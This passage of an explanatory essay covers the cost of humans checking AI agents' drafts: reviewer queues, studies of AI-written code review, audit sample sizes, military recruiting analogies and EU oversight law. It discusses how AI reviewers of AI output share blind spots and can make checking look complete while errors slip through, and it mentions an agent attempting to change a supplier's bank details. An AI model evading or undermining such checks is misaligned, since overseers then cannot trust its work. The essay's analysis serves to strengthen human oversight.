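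The display put a green tick beside each requirement the agent had assessed as met, even when that assessment was wrong. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the ticks contributed to the false confidence. An invoice agent should therefore show the clerk the evidence and let her decide whether to tick the requirement. Links are also a poor way to find omissions, because a clerk can confirm that an amount matches the linked line in the accounts without learning that the agent missed a credit note.

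Tests help where someone can write down what a correct result looks like. In *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024), programmers reported less mental load when an AI assistant generated tests along with its code, partly because they had fewer suggestions to evaluate. When factory defects are very rare, Baudin recommends simple gauges and mistake-proofing devices on the production line, which test every part without adding labour. In an office, a program can likewise compare each draft with the accounts, so the clerk can concentrate on what the program cannot check, such as whether the answer deals with the supplier's complaint.

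She has less to read when changes are small and answers follow a fixed structure. If the agent revises an earlier answer, it can mark the words it changed. If most answers follow the same form, the agent can fill in only the amount, date, reference number and reason, and ordinary software can insert them into approved wording. She can then find each field in the same place and check it against a single record.

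The office can test whether such changes work by planting known defects in some drafts, timing how long clerks take to find them, and removing any they miss before the answers go out. If Lijo's formula holds, κ is about 1.44 times the number of minutes within which clerks find half of the planted defects. For example, κ is about 5 if they find half within 3.5 minutes, and about 20 if they need 14 minutes. Planted defects may be easier to find than real ones, so a measured κ just under the 11-minute limit is not enough to conclude that the agent is worth using.

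## Reviewer time as the limit on useful output

A company can have an agent produce as many drafts as it likes, but only a limited number of people know the work well enough to review them, and even easy drafts take time to check. An agent can save money on every draft and still leave the company worse off if reviewing the drafts keeps those people from more valuable work.

### The worth of a reviewer's hour

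Suppose an agent takes over answers that a junior clerk used to write at a cost of $10 each. An experienced clerk, paid $30 an hour, spends 12 minutes checking each draft, which costs $6 in wages. Counting only wages, the company saves $4 per answer, or $400 a week on 100 answers. But the checking takes 20 hours a week that the experienced clerk used to spend tracing duplicate payments, which recovered $80 an hour. Using the agent therefore loses the company $1,600 a week in recovered payments and saves the $1,000 it used to spend on the junior clerk's answers. On these invented figures, the agent is worth using only if an hour of the experienced clerk's time is worth less than $50.

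Economists call the value of the next-best use of something its opportunity cost. If the company could hire an equally good clerk tomorrow for $30 an hour, it would keep hiring until another hour of a clerk's work was worth only about $30. But finding and training a clerk takes months, and if the company raises pay to attract one more, it may have to give everyone already there the same raise, as Gay and Nelson pointed out about military re-enlistment. Until the new clerk is trained, an hour of an experienced clerk's time can be worth much more than the wage.

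When review time is scarce, an office should rank jobs by how much they save per minute of review. Suppose that, before the cost of review, the agent saves $12 on a disputed query that takes 24 minutes to review and $4 on a routine one that takes 5 minutes. Routine queries are then the better use of review time, even though each saves only a third as much, because 20 hours of review will cover 240 of them, saving $960, or 50 disputed queries, saving $600.

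When reviewer time is scarce, a reviewer should also spend less of it on each draft. If the clerk's time is worth $80 an hour and everyone else's is worth $30, the best checking time in the invoice example falls from 12.3 minutes to about 7, and escaped defects rise from 0.85 to 2.3 per cent of answers.

### How waiting grows

A busy reviewer also takes longer to get to new work. In the standard model of a queue with one server, drafts arrive at random, and the time each review takes varies randomly around an average. If the reviewer is busy for a share ρ (rho) of the time, then

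average wait, in review-times = ρ ÷ (1 − ρ)

To see why, let *W* be the average wait, measured in review-times. Each draft spends an average of *W* + 1 review-times with the reviewer, counting its own review. About ρ drafts arrive per review-time, so at a typical moment ρ(*W* + 1) drafts are waiting or under review. A new draft waits one review-time, on average, for each of them. Therefore *W* = ρ(*W* + 1), which rearranges to the formula.

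| Share of time the reviewer is busy | Average wait in review-times | Average wait if a review takes 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 15 minutes |
| 80% | 4 | 1 hour |
| 90% | 9 | 2 hours 15 minutes |
| 95% | 19 | 4 hours 45 minutes |

A reviewer who needs 15 minutes per draft can finish at most 32 in an eight-hour day. If about 26 drafts arrive each day, the reviewer is busy 80 per cent of the time and the wait is an hour. If about 30 arrive, the reviewer is busy 95 per cent of the time and the wait is almost five times as long. If more than 32 arrive each day, the queue keeps growing. Idle time keeps the wait short, so a manager who fills the reviewer's free fifth of the day with more drafts will make the wait much longer.

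Real queues can be shorter or longer than this. If every review took exactly the same time, the average wait would halve. If two reviewers share one queue and are each busy 95 per cent of the time, drafts wait about 9 review-times on average instead of 19. But if an agent delivers 30 drafts at once, the average draft waits more than three and a half hours, even if the reviewer has nothing else to do.

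### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by the number of pull requests merged (accepted) per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., July 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

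| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median size of a pull request | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Pull requests with at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated review | about 19% | about 84% |

The company reached its target in the tenth month, but AI may not have caused all of the increase. He and colleagues estimated the gain from using AI at about 1.5 times by comparing developers who adopted it with others at the company in the same months. The rest of the increase occurred across all developers at once, and how much of it was due to AI cannot be determined from the data. The company also had unusually favourable conditions, with no limits on AI spending and many new projects.

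The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, and they were larger. Reviewers coped mainly by approving more of them without comment. The median reviewer still commented on about three a month, while the number approved without comment roughly doubled.

AI-written changes also took about 20 per cent longer to get from the first human review to a decision than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month. They drew about 9 per cent more human comments but did not go through more rounds of revision. He and colleagues think the delay reflects limited reviewer capacity more than extra rework by the authors, though AI-written changes may also have been more complex in ways the comparison did not capture.

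The delays followed the pattern of an overloaded queue. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of changes that received a written human comment took more than about 63 hours from start to finish. That threshold peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 hours in 2026. Delays across all changes shrank in 2026 because more changes went through without a written human comment.

The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, even though people scrutinized the code much less. This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. The human reviews that disappeared may have been catching few serious faults, or the automated reviewers may have caught those faults instead.

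The steady share of changes reversed is weaker evidence that the code was as good as before. Developers reverse a change when somebody notices a problem and undoing the change is the easiest remedy. They may fix other faults with a further change, and some faults take years to cause trouble. He and colleagues found no sign that bug fixes were especially common in the two weeks after an AI-written change, but they could not tell whether a fix concerned the same files. The company may also have used AI for safer changes. Even with a steady share, the number of reversals per developer rose about 1.4-fold, while pull requests per developer rose 1.8-fold.

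### Who reviews AI-written code

When an author submits code without explaining or testing it properly, the reviewer has to do that work. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, call this "reviewability debt". They surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries, who mostly did not object to AI-written code itself and were willing to review it if the change was limited in scope, came with reasons and evidence of testing, and had a person who would answer questions about it and maintain it later.

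Rahman and colleagues also describe *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), which analysed 278,790 review conversations and found that human reviewers went through 11.8 per cent more rounds of discussion on AI-written code than on human-written code. Conversations about human-written code averaged 1.76 rounds, so this is roughly one extra round in every five conversations. The added burden per conversation is modest, so the number of changes probably matters more.

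*On Autopilot?* (Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues, 2026) examined merged changes in open-source projects. Of the changes that people had written with AI, 79 per cent had received no comment or review from another person, compared with about 20 per cent of those written without AI. The AI-assisted changes may have been easier, but Gao and colleagues did not check this.

Merging agent-written code without human review may have been a passing phase. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half of merged agent-written changes on GitHub had no human review in mid-2025, but by early 2026 the share had fallen close to the 14 per cent typical of human-written changes. For 40.1 per cent of agent-written changes, only the developer who had run the agent examined the code. Agent-written changes get more independent review than human-written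 ones if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, and less if not.

AI can also help with reviewing. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590 for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*. Of those surveyed, 82 per cent had used AI for review. Most respondents thought AI had made their reviews better (78 per cent) and faster (68 per cent). But people who used AI for review found it no easier to keep up with the volume, and if anything slightly harder, probably because the people with the most to review had the most reason to try AI.

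Both results can be true. If AI cuts the time per review by a fifth but the number of reviews doubles, the reviewer spends 60 per cent more time reviewing. The tools also leave work to do, as 54 per cent of respondents said that AI comments missed important issues at least half the time. The survey relied on people's own impressions, and only about 9 per cent of those invited took part. When asked about remedies other than AI review, respondents most often chose having authors review their own work before submitting it. An accounts office could likewise require whoever orders a draft to check it before it goes to a specialist.

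### Projects that limited outside contributions

Maintainers of open-source projects, who decide which outside contributions to accept, met the problem early because strangers can send them any amount of work. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, used to pay people who reported security flaws. According to *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (Afroz, Miller and colleagues, 2026), they once had to screen about six reports for each real flaw, but AI-generated reports raised that number to 20 or 30.

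The curl project struggled to find a quick way to screen out bad reports. Daniel Stenberg, its lead developer, added a form that asked whether the reporter had used AI, but people stopped admitting it after three or four reports, according to LWN, a news site covering open-source software. Banned users could open new accounts, and public shaming helped only a little. The project stopped paying for reports in January 2026, though people can still submit them, according to TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*.

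Afroz and colleagues looked for the same pressure in 294 widely used projects. The number of pull requests rose in 2025, while the share of one-time contributors' pull requests that maintainers accepted was 18 per cent lower than projected from earlier trends. Any break from the trend in 2025 is counted as an effect of AI, but other changes that year could have contributed.

Some projects have limited or closed outside contributions. WooCommerce, which makes software for online shops, limited pull requests from outsiders to give its maintainers more time for review. tldraw, a drawing tool, temporarily closed all outside pull requests, according to *To Ban or not to Ban?* (2026). The same study quotes maintainers of another project who did not want to be "babysitting someone's Claude instance".

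Projects can have reason to refuse outside code even when its quality is good. *Open Source Stewardship Communities* (Robles and German, 2026) describes projects that turn away outside code, whether or not AI wrote it, while their own maintainers make heavy use of agents. Ladybird, a web browser, no longer accepts public pull requests but still welcomes bug reports and testing. A maintainer who knows the project may need less time to have an agent write the same change and check the result than to understand a stranger's version.

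But reviewing outsiders' code was also how projects found and trained new maintainers. Robles and German warn that a small group with good agents can keep a project active for years without preparing anyone to take over.

### Why checking may stay scarce

In the model by Catalini and colleagues, the whole economy meets this limit. Its two costs, of automating a task and of verifying the result, are in simplified form

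cost to automate = complexity of the task ÷ (computing power × available knowledge)

cost to verify = worth of an expert's hour × feedback time ÷ expert's experience

Feedback time is how long it takes to find out whether a result is good, which ranges from milliseconds for some programming errors to years for an investment. Doubling computing power halves the cost to automate but doesn't change the cost to verify. More experienced experts need less time to check a result, but their checks may not be cheaper. If one expert works twice as fast as another but their time is worth three times as much, each check costs 50% more.

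A company automates a task when an agent is cheaper than a person, and verifies the result only if checking costs less than the company is willing to spend. Catalini and colleagues use the term "runaway risk zone" for tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify. Companies still have a reason to use agents for these tasks, because they keep the savings while other people bear part of the harm. The accounts department was in a similar position, since it lost only 60 of the 600 minutes an error took up. Customers who cannot tell checked work from unchecked work may also choose the cheaper supplier, which puts careful companies at a disadvantage.

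The supply of experts may also shrink. In the model, people need both study and practice to gain expertise, and existing expertise fades or becomes outdated. If agents take all the junior work, people get no practice and cannot become experts through study alone. If a tenth of existing expertise were then lost each year, about 60 per cent would remain after five years. Experts' corrections can also serve as training data that helps automate their own jobs.

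Catalini and colleagues cite a study that found a 16 per cent relative fall in employment among people aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, concentrated where AI replaced work instead of assisting with it. On-the-job training may be declining too. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 62 per cent said that their discussions with authors felt less like mentoring than before, and 19 per cent disagreed. Neither result shows that reviewers are already becoming less capable. Catalini and colleagues suggest simulated practice as a substitute for junior work. An accounts office could also have trainees answer some queries by hand, accepting that this takes longer, so that it has reviewers later.

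The model is theoretical, and its treatment of feedback time probably overstates the cost of checking for many jobs. A clerk can check a payment date against the accounts instead of waiting months for an auditor to find an error. Catalini and colleagues accept that some results, such as mathematical proofs, are much easier to check than to produce. The evidence on the drift towards unchecked work is mixed. The company that doubled its output moved towards less checking, but on GitHub the share of agent-written changes without human review fell.

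### Using AI to check AI

Reviewers' hours would matter much less if software did most of the checking. If automatic checks could settle half of all drafts without a person, and the rest took no longer to review than before, a reviewer who had been busy 95 per cent of the time would be busy less than half the time. The average wait would fall from 19 times the length of a review to less than the length of one. Some software projects already work roughly this way. Latent Space's *PR not welcome* describes "software factories" in which a team of agents reproduces a reported bug, writes a fix and reviews it before a person decides whether to merge it.

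An AI reviewer may share the agent's blind spots even if it is not a copy of the agent. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that two models from the same family are not independent checkers, because they share training data and design. Suppose two AI reviewers each miss 20 per cent of defects. If their misses are independent, 4 per cent of defects get past both, but if they miss the same defects, 20 per cent do, as many as with one reviewer.

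The problem is worse if the agent has already checked its own draft, because another copy of the same model then has to look for the errors the first one missed. An AI reviewer that has only the code can find contradictions in it but cannot tell whether it does what the customer wanted. A written specification or a set of tests gives the reviewer something independent to compare the code with.

Catalini and colleagues add that AI checking can hide the problem, because the share of work recorded as checked stays high while errors get past both the agent and its reviewer. How often this happens is hard to establish from public records. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) assembled a large collection of such reviews but could not measure errors shared by the agent and its reviewer, because the data did not identify the models or the true defects.

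An office can test whether a second reviewer helps by using the same planted defects it uses to time its clerks. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) sets up a test of this kind with 150 known errors in 30 pieces of software, which it gives to the model that wrote them, to new sessions of the same model and to models from other developers. It cautions that the comparison does not separate independence from ability, since another developer's model may find more errors because it is better at reviewing. An office choosing a pair of reviewers should record the share of planted defects that both miss. If each reviewer misses 20 per cent alone but only about 4 per cent get past both, the second reviewer is worth running. If nearly 20 per cent still get past both, the office should put the effort into a different kind of check.

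## Setting the threshold for deployment and the evidence it needs

Once an office has measured an agent's errors and the time people spend on them, it has to decide what result is good enough. The armed services faced the same decision about recruits. Until 1980, they justified their enlistment standards mainly by results at training schools. By then those results were a poor guide, especially in the Army, where staffing needs practically forced the schools to pass everyone, according to the National Research Council.

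### Hands-on tests and a model of costs

That year the Department of Defense began the Job Performance Measurement Project, which gave first-term troops in 25 jobs across the four services hands-on tests of their work. People in Categories I and II scored about half a standard deviation higher than people in Category IV. With a gap that size, roughly three in ten of the lower group would still score above the higher group's average. Experience made up some of the difference, since a Category IV recruit with three years' service scored about as well as a Category IIIA recruit with one.

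The tests showed that the AFQT predicted performance reasonably well, but they did not show what score to require. The project therefore built a model that compared the expected performance of each kind of recruit with their cost. Planners could use it to estimate, for example, how a 10 per cent cut in the recruiting budget would affect performance.

RAND used a simpler version of this reasoning in an earlier calculation, which counted "qualified man-months", the months served by first-term soldiers who could pass the Army's skill test. The pass mark was 60 per cent, which about 95 per cent of non-commissioned officers in several jobs could reach. Among infantrymen, 70 per cent of Category IV soldiers passed, as did over 90 per cent of those in Categories I and II.

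Suppose, using invented figures, that a month of service costs the Army $1,250 for a Category IV soldier and $1,500 for a higher-scoring one, including pay and a share of recruiting and training. Dividing each cost by the pass rate gives $1,786 per qualified month for the Category IV soldier and $1,667 for the higher scorer, so the higher scorer is better value. But each additional high scorer costs more to attract than the last. Once the next one costs more than about $1,607 per month of service, the Category IV soldier is better value.

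The cheapest mix therefore includes both Category IV recruits and higher-scoring ones. For infantrymen, RAND's model put the Category IV share at about 18 per cent. Half of the Army's 1980 recruits were in Category IV, and that mix cost much more per qualified month. The calculation did not count supervisors' time, so it does not measure net productivity.

The services did not base their standards on such models. In 1985 they told Congress what quality of recruit they would need for the next five years, and their figures closely matched their 1984 recruits. By 1992, after the forces had shrunk, only 1 per cent of recruits were in Category IV, and three quarters were high school graduates who scored in the top half of the range. The National Research Council's analysts found very little basis in research for standards that high. The services had in effect asked for whatever recruits they could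 get. An office that sets its threshold after seeing an agent's results may likewise choose one that the agent happens to pass.

### Limits and preparatory courses

In 1981 Congress capped Category IV at 20 per cent of new recruits, before the analysts had finished their work. The limit is now 4 per cent of the people a service enlists in a year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Future Servicemember Preparatory Courses* (2026), though the Secretary of Defense can approve up to 20 per cent. Recruits without a high school diploma must score at least 31, which rules out Category IV. A service that exceeds 10 per cent must also run a preparatory course for its Category IV recruits and report the results to Congress. A service that takes more low-scoring recruits, up to the 20 per cent maximum, therefore has to accept more oversight.

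The Army and Navy already run such courses, which they started in 2022 and 2023 because they were short of recruits. People whose test scores are too low, or who have too much body fat, spend three weeks studying or getting fitter before basic training, and can repeat the course for up to 90 days. The Army's academic course takes recruits who scored from 21 to 30 and lets them move on once they score above 30. About 32,000 soldiers had graduated from the Army's courses by January 2025. In October 2025 the Army decided that recruits could take the academic course or the fitness course but not both (Military Times, *Army scales back eligibility for future soldier prep course*, 2025). *Army's Future Soldier Prep Course here to stay amid recruiting boom* (Seck, 2026) reports that the programme will continue even though recruiting is booming, and quotes a general who describes radical improvement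 among participants.

Recruits take the course after enlisting, so officials disagreed about which of their scores should count towards the limit. By the end of March 2025, 11.3 per cent of the Navy's recruits for that fiscal year were in Category IV based on their enlistment scores. The Navy calculated 7.2 per cent because it used the later scores of those who had improved. The DoD Inspector General objected in *The DoD’s Calculation and Reporting of Future Servicemember Preparatory Course Graduates* (2025) that the Navy had passed the 10 per cent mark at which closer oversight begins. The department's personnel office replied that the law did not require the services to use a recruit's first score.

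An earlier review by the DoD Inspector General (2025) found that the Army let trainees retake the test after as few as seven days, although its own policy required six months between attempts. In December 2025, Congress changed the law to let the services exclude graduates from the Category IV count if they reach Category III in the fiscal year they enlisted.

The new law settles how to count these recruits, but it is still unclear whether a three-week course makes them better at their jobs. The Congressional Research Service found no studies of graduates' job performance, and the figures on who leaves are mixed.

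| Recruits who left | Academic course | No course |
|---|---|---|
| Army: during basic training | 15.3% | 11.3% |
| Navy: during basic training | 0.7% | 10% |
| Navy: in the six months after basic training | 10.6% | 0.6% |

Judged only by the Navy's basic training, the course looked like a great success, but six months later about 11 per cent of each Navy group had left.

An office can similarly overestimate an agent by retesting it on the same queries after each change to the agent's instructions. The results will improve partly because the instructions have come to fit those queries, so each retest needs new queries.

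### The scoring error of 1976 to 1980

Limits on low-scoring recruits work only if the scores are accurate. In 1976 the services introduced a new version of the ASVAB with a mistake in the formula for converting its results to percentiles. The mistake inflated the lower scores by 15 to 17 percentile points, according to CNA's *Solving a Marine Corps Recruiting Mystery*. An applicant with a reported score of 31, just inside Category III, might have had a true score of about 15.

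General Robert Barrow, who was in charge of Marine recruit training, told Bill Sims of the Center for Naval Analyses (now CNA) that drill instructors found the latest recruits slow, even though their test scores were the best ever. Sims traced the discrepancy to the scoring. The Office of the Secretary of Defense doubted that the test could be so wrong and ordered further studies from testing companies, which confirmed the result. Sims also found that some recruiters were coaching applicants on the test, and worked out a way to identify them.

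Warne, citing Laurence and Ramsberger, says the services mistakenly admitted 423,590 people in Categories IV and V, more than Project 100,000 admitted in total. CNA gives about 360,000, and the National Research Council about 250,000. The three figures probably count different groups, since many people in Category IV were eligible to enlist.

On any of these counts, the error badly misled policymakers. A 1977 review concluded that recruits' aptitude had risen since the draft ended, with only about 6 per cent of them in Category IV. According to CNA, the corrected scores put 35 per cent of 1980 recruits in Category IV, compared with 21 per cent of young civilians.

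The error lasted for four years partly because the services had little other evidence to check the scores against. Army schools passed nearly everyone, and soldiers' test scores had little relation to their promotions or their supervisors' ratings. Regular hands-on tests of a random sample of recruits might have exposed the problem much sooner. An office that relies on a vendor's accuracy figure takes the same risk. If clerks complain that a supposedly better agent is giving them more trouble, the office should promptly audit the agent's drafts.

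### One threshold for each job and level of supervision

The deployment threshold is the measured standard that an agent must meet, for a given job, before an office uses it at a given level of supervision. *US Army revamps recruiting to focus on 'precision' screening for high-need jobs* (Seck, 2026) reports that the Army is moving towards "precision" screening for jobs it urgently needs to fill, such as air defence, unmanned systems and cyber work. An office should be at least as specific about an agent, because a model that qualifies for one job may not qualify for another.

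Even within one job, the threshold depends on how easy the drafts are to check. Applying the earlier formulas to the invoice example gives the following error rates.

| Cheapest choice | Drafts with source links (κ = 5) | Drafts without links (κ = 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Send drafts unchecked | below 0.85% | below 3.4% |
| Check every draft | 0.85% to about 48% | 3.4% to about 5.4% |
| Write answers by hand | above about 48% | above about 5.4% |

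The 48 per cent limit is too high in practice, because it is based on a repair still taking only ten minutes when half the drafts are wrong. The table also leaves out the time spent setting up the agent and any shortage of reviewers.

These thresholds minimise total time, which may not be the office's only aim. They would let the office send unlinked drafts unchecked even if 3 per cent were defective, three times the rate for answers clerks write by hand. If the office does not want to send suppliers that many wrong answers, it can set a lower limit and accept that the work will take longer.

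### Running the trial and widening use

1. Before the trial, write down the job, the level of supervision, the threshold, the sample size and the results that would stop the trial. Name someone with the authority to stop it.

2. Run the agent beside existing work. Clerks answer every query as usual, while the agent writes drafts that nobody sends. Auditing those drafts gives a first estimate of the error rate at no risk to suppliers, but it cannot show how much time the agent would save.

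3. Let clerks use the drafts, with full checking, for a randomly chosen tenth of the queries. Measure time and escaped defects as in the randomised trial described earlier.

4. If the results meet the threshold, extend checked use to half of the queries and then to all of them, reviewing the results at each stage.

5. Stop checking only those types of query for which the audits justify it, and again begin with a tenth of them.

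6. Keep auditing a random sample. Let a computer choose the drafts, and have someone other than the usual clerk examine them.

The office needs a stopping rule that reacts to a real decline in quality but seldom to bad luck. Suppose it audits one in five linked drafts before they go out, sends the rest unchecked, and returns to full checking if it finds a fourth defect within a batch of 100 audited drafts. If the error rate is exactly at the threshold of 0.85 per cent, a batch has about a 1 per cent chance of triggering the rule. If the rate has risen to 10 per cent, the chance is 99 per cent. At 3 per cent it is about 35 per cent, so a smaller decline could continue for several batches before triggering the rule.

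Such a rule takes time to work. At 100 queries a week, the office audits 20. If a tenth of the drafts become defective, it will find the fourth defect after about 40 audits, or two weeks. By then about 16 defective answers will have gone out, causing about 160 hours of trouble. Auditing more drafts in the days after a change would shorten the delay. Some errors, such as an attempt to change a supplier's bank details, should stop the agent at once, whatever the count.

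The office should repeat the test when the model, the instructions or the type of query changes. For a quick first check, it can rerun old queries with known answers, because software can compare many of the new drafts with the correct figures. It then needs to check a fresh sample of current work. If the supplier can update the model without notice, the office should ask for a fixed version or audit often enough to notice a change.

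A change that makes drafts easier to check also requires a new decision. If drafts have no links and 2 per cent are defective, the office does best to send every draft unchecked. If the agent then starts including links, checking each draft for about four minutes becomes worthwhile, even if the error rate stays the same.

### How many clean audits are enough

An office that wants to stop checking needs good evidence that the error rate is below the no-check threshold. If a share *q* of drafts are defective, the chance that *k* randomly chosen drafts are all clean is (1 − *q*)^*k*. The office can choose *k* so that an agent exactly at the threshold would have only a 5 per cent chance of producing such a clean sample. Because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3, this gives

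clean audits needed ≈ 3 ÷ no-check threshold

With source links, the threshold is 0.85 per cent and the exact formula gives 352 drafts, which matches Lijo's calculation. Without links, the threshold is 3.4 per cent and the office needs only 87 drafts.

The second number is smaller because the agent is held to a lower standard, not because it is safer. Unlinked drafts take so long to check that checking is worthwhile only if more than 3.4 per cent are defective, and ruling out an error rate that high takes fewer audits.

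The smaller sample takes just as long to audit as the larger one. To find 95 per cent of the defects, an auditor needs about three times the search time, which is 15 minutes for a linked draft and an hour for an unlinked one, so each sample takes about 88 hours. In general, the auditor needs 3(*c* − *R*) ÷ κ drafts at 3κ minutes each. κ cancels out and the total is 9(*c* − *R*) minutes, so the audit needed to justify not checking takes longer when an escaped defect costs more.

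Hasty audits miss defects, which makes clean results weaker evidence than they look. An auditor who spends five minutes on each linked draft finds only 63 per cent of the defects, so the office would need about 560 clean results instead of 352. If auditors found 39 per cent, as the programmers did in the experiment with hidden faults, the office would need about 900.

Requiring a sample with no defects also excludes many agents that are good enough. An agent with an error rate of 0.5 per cent, comfortably below the threshold, has only a 17 per cent chance of producing 352 clean drafts in a row. The office can instead check about 560 drafts and allow one defect, or about 740 and allow two, with the same 95 per cent confidence.

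It has to choose one of these rules in advance and count every audit. If it restarts the count after each defect, an agent that is not good enough will eventually pass. An agent with a true error rate of 1 per cent would reach 352 clean drafts in about one attempt in 34.

An office that already checks every draft can gather much of this evidence as it works. At 100 queries a week, it would have 352 results in under four weeks, and each check would take only about three minutes longer. An office with 15 queries a week would need more than 23 weeks. If it expects to replace the model after 26 weeks, it would have little time to benefit, so it might as well keep checking every draft. Alternatively, it could pool its audits with other offices that use the same instructions for similar queries.

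### What audits and benchmarks cannot establish

A benchmark score can help an office choose which agents to try, but it cannot replace these audits. Even if a model got all 220 GDPval tasks right, that result would rule out only error rates above about 1.4 per cent, which is not strict enough for linked invoice drafts. The result would also apply only to work like GDPval's, whereas an office has its own records, instructions and definition of a defect. The office also has to measure its own search time and downstream cost, because the threshold depends on them.

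Local audits have limits too, because no feasible sample can rule out a rare disaster. At 15 minutes each, the 150,000 clean audits needed in the forged-invoice example would take one person nearly 20 years, and the office would have replaced the model many times by then. Forgers can also change their methods, which would make past audits weak evidence about the next forgery. The office has to rely on spending limits and restricted permissions instead.

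### Choosing a level of supervision

| Decision | When to choose it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reject | No level of supervision beats the best alternative, or the office cannot limit a loss it could not afford | Invoice drafts without links, 10 per cent defective |
| Use with full checking | Checked use beats the alternative, reviewers have time, and the error rate is above the no-check threshold or still uncertain | Invoice drafts with links, 10 per cent defective |
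| Use with sampling | Audits show that the error rate is below the no-check threshold, but errors could go unnoticed for some time | Invoice drafts with links, after 352 clean audits |
| Use unchecked | The error rate is below the threshold, and readers would soon notice errors and could cheaply correct them | Internal notes in which a mistake wastes 40 minutes |

The audits sample notes mainly to detect changes in the error rate, and catching individual defects is secondary, so they don't conflict with Deming's rule to test every part or none. Dropping them makes sense only if the office would learn of a rise in errors some other way, such as through complaints from the people who read the notes.

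A job can qualify for unchecked use even if audits find many defects. The internal notes, for example, can go unchecked if their defect rate is below about 17 per cent. If 10 of 100 audited notes are defective, the office can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below about 16 per cent, so the notes narrowly qualify.

### Where the law requires human oversight

The law can require human oversight even when these calculations show that it isn't worth the cost. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The design must let those people understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it, and must help them avoid relying on it automatically. High-risk uses include screening job applicants and judging whether individuals are creditworthy, but not answering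 routine invoice queries.

Article 14 requires oversight in proportion to the risk and to how independently the system acts. It does not generally require someone to check every output, so sampling may be enough for some high-risk uses. The rules are stricter for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, where two competent people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

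The EU AI Act originally required most high-risk systems to comply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A company should confirm which date now applies to its system. The EU's data protection law separately restricts fully automated decisions about individuals that have legal or similarly serious effects.

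Where such a rule applies, the office should remove any option that breaks it before comparing costs. If every remaining option costs more than doing the work by hand, the agent is not worth using for that job, however few errors it makes.
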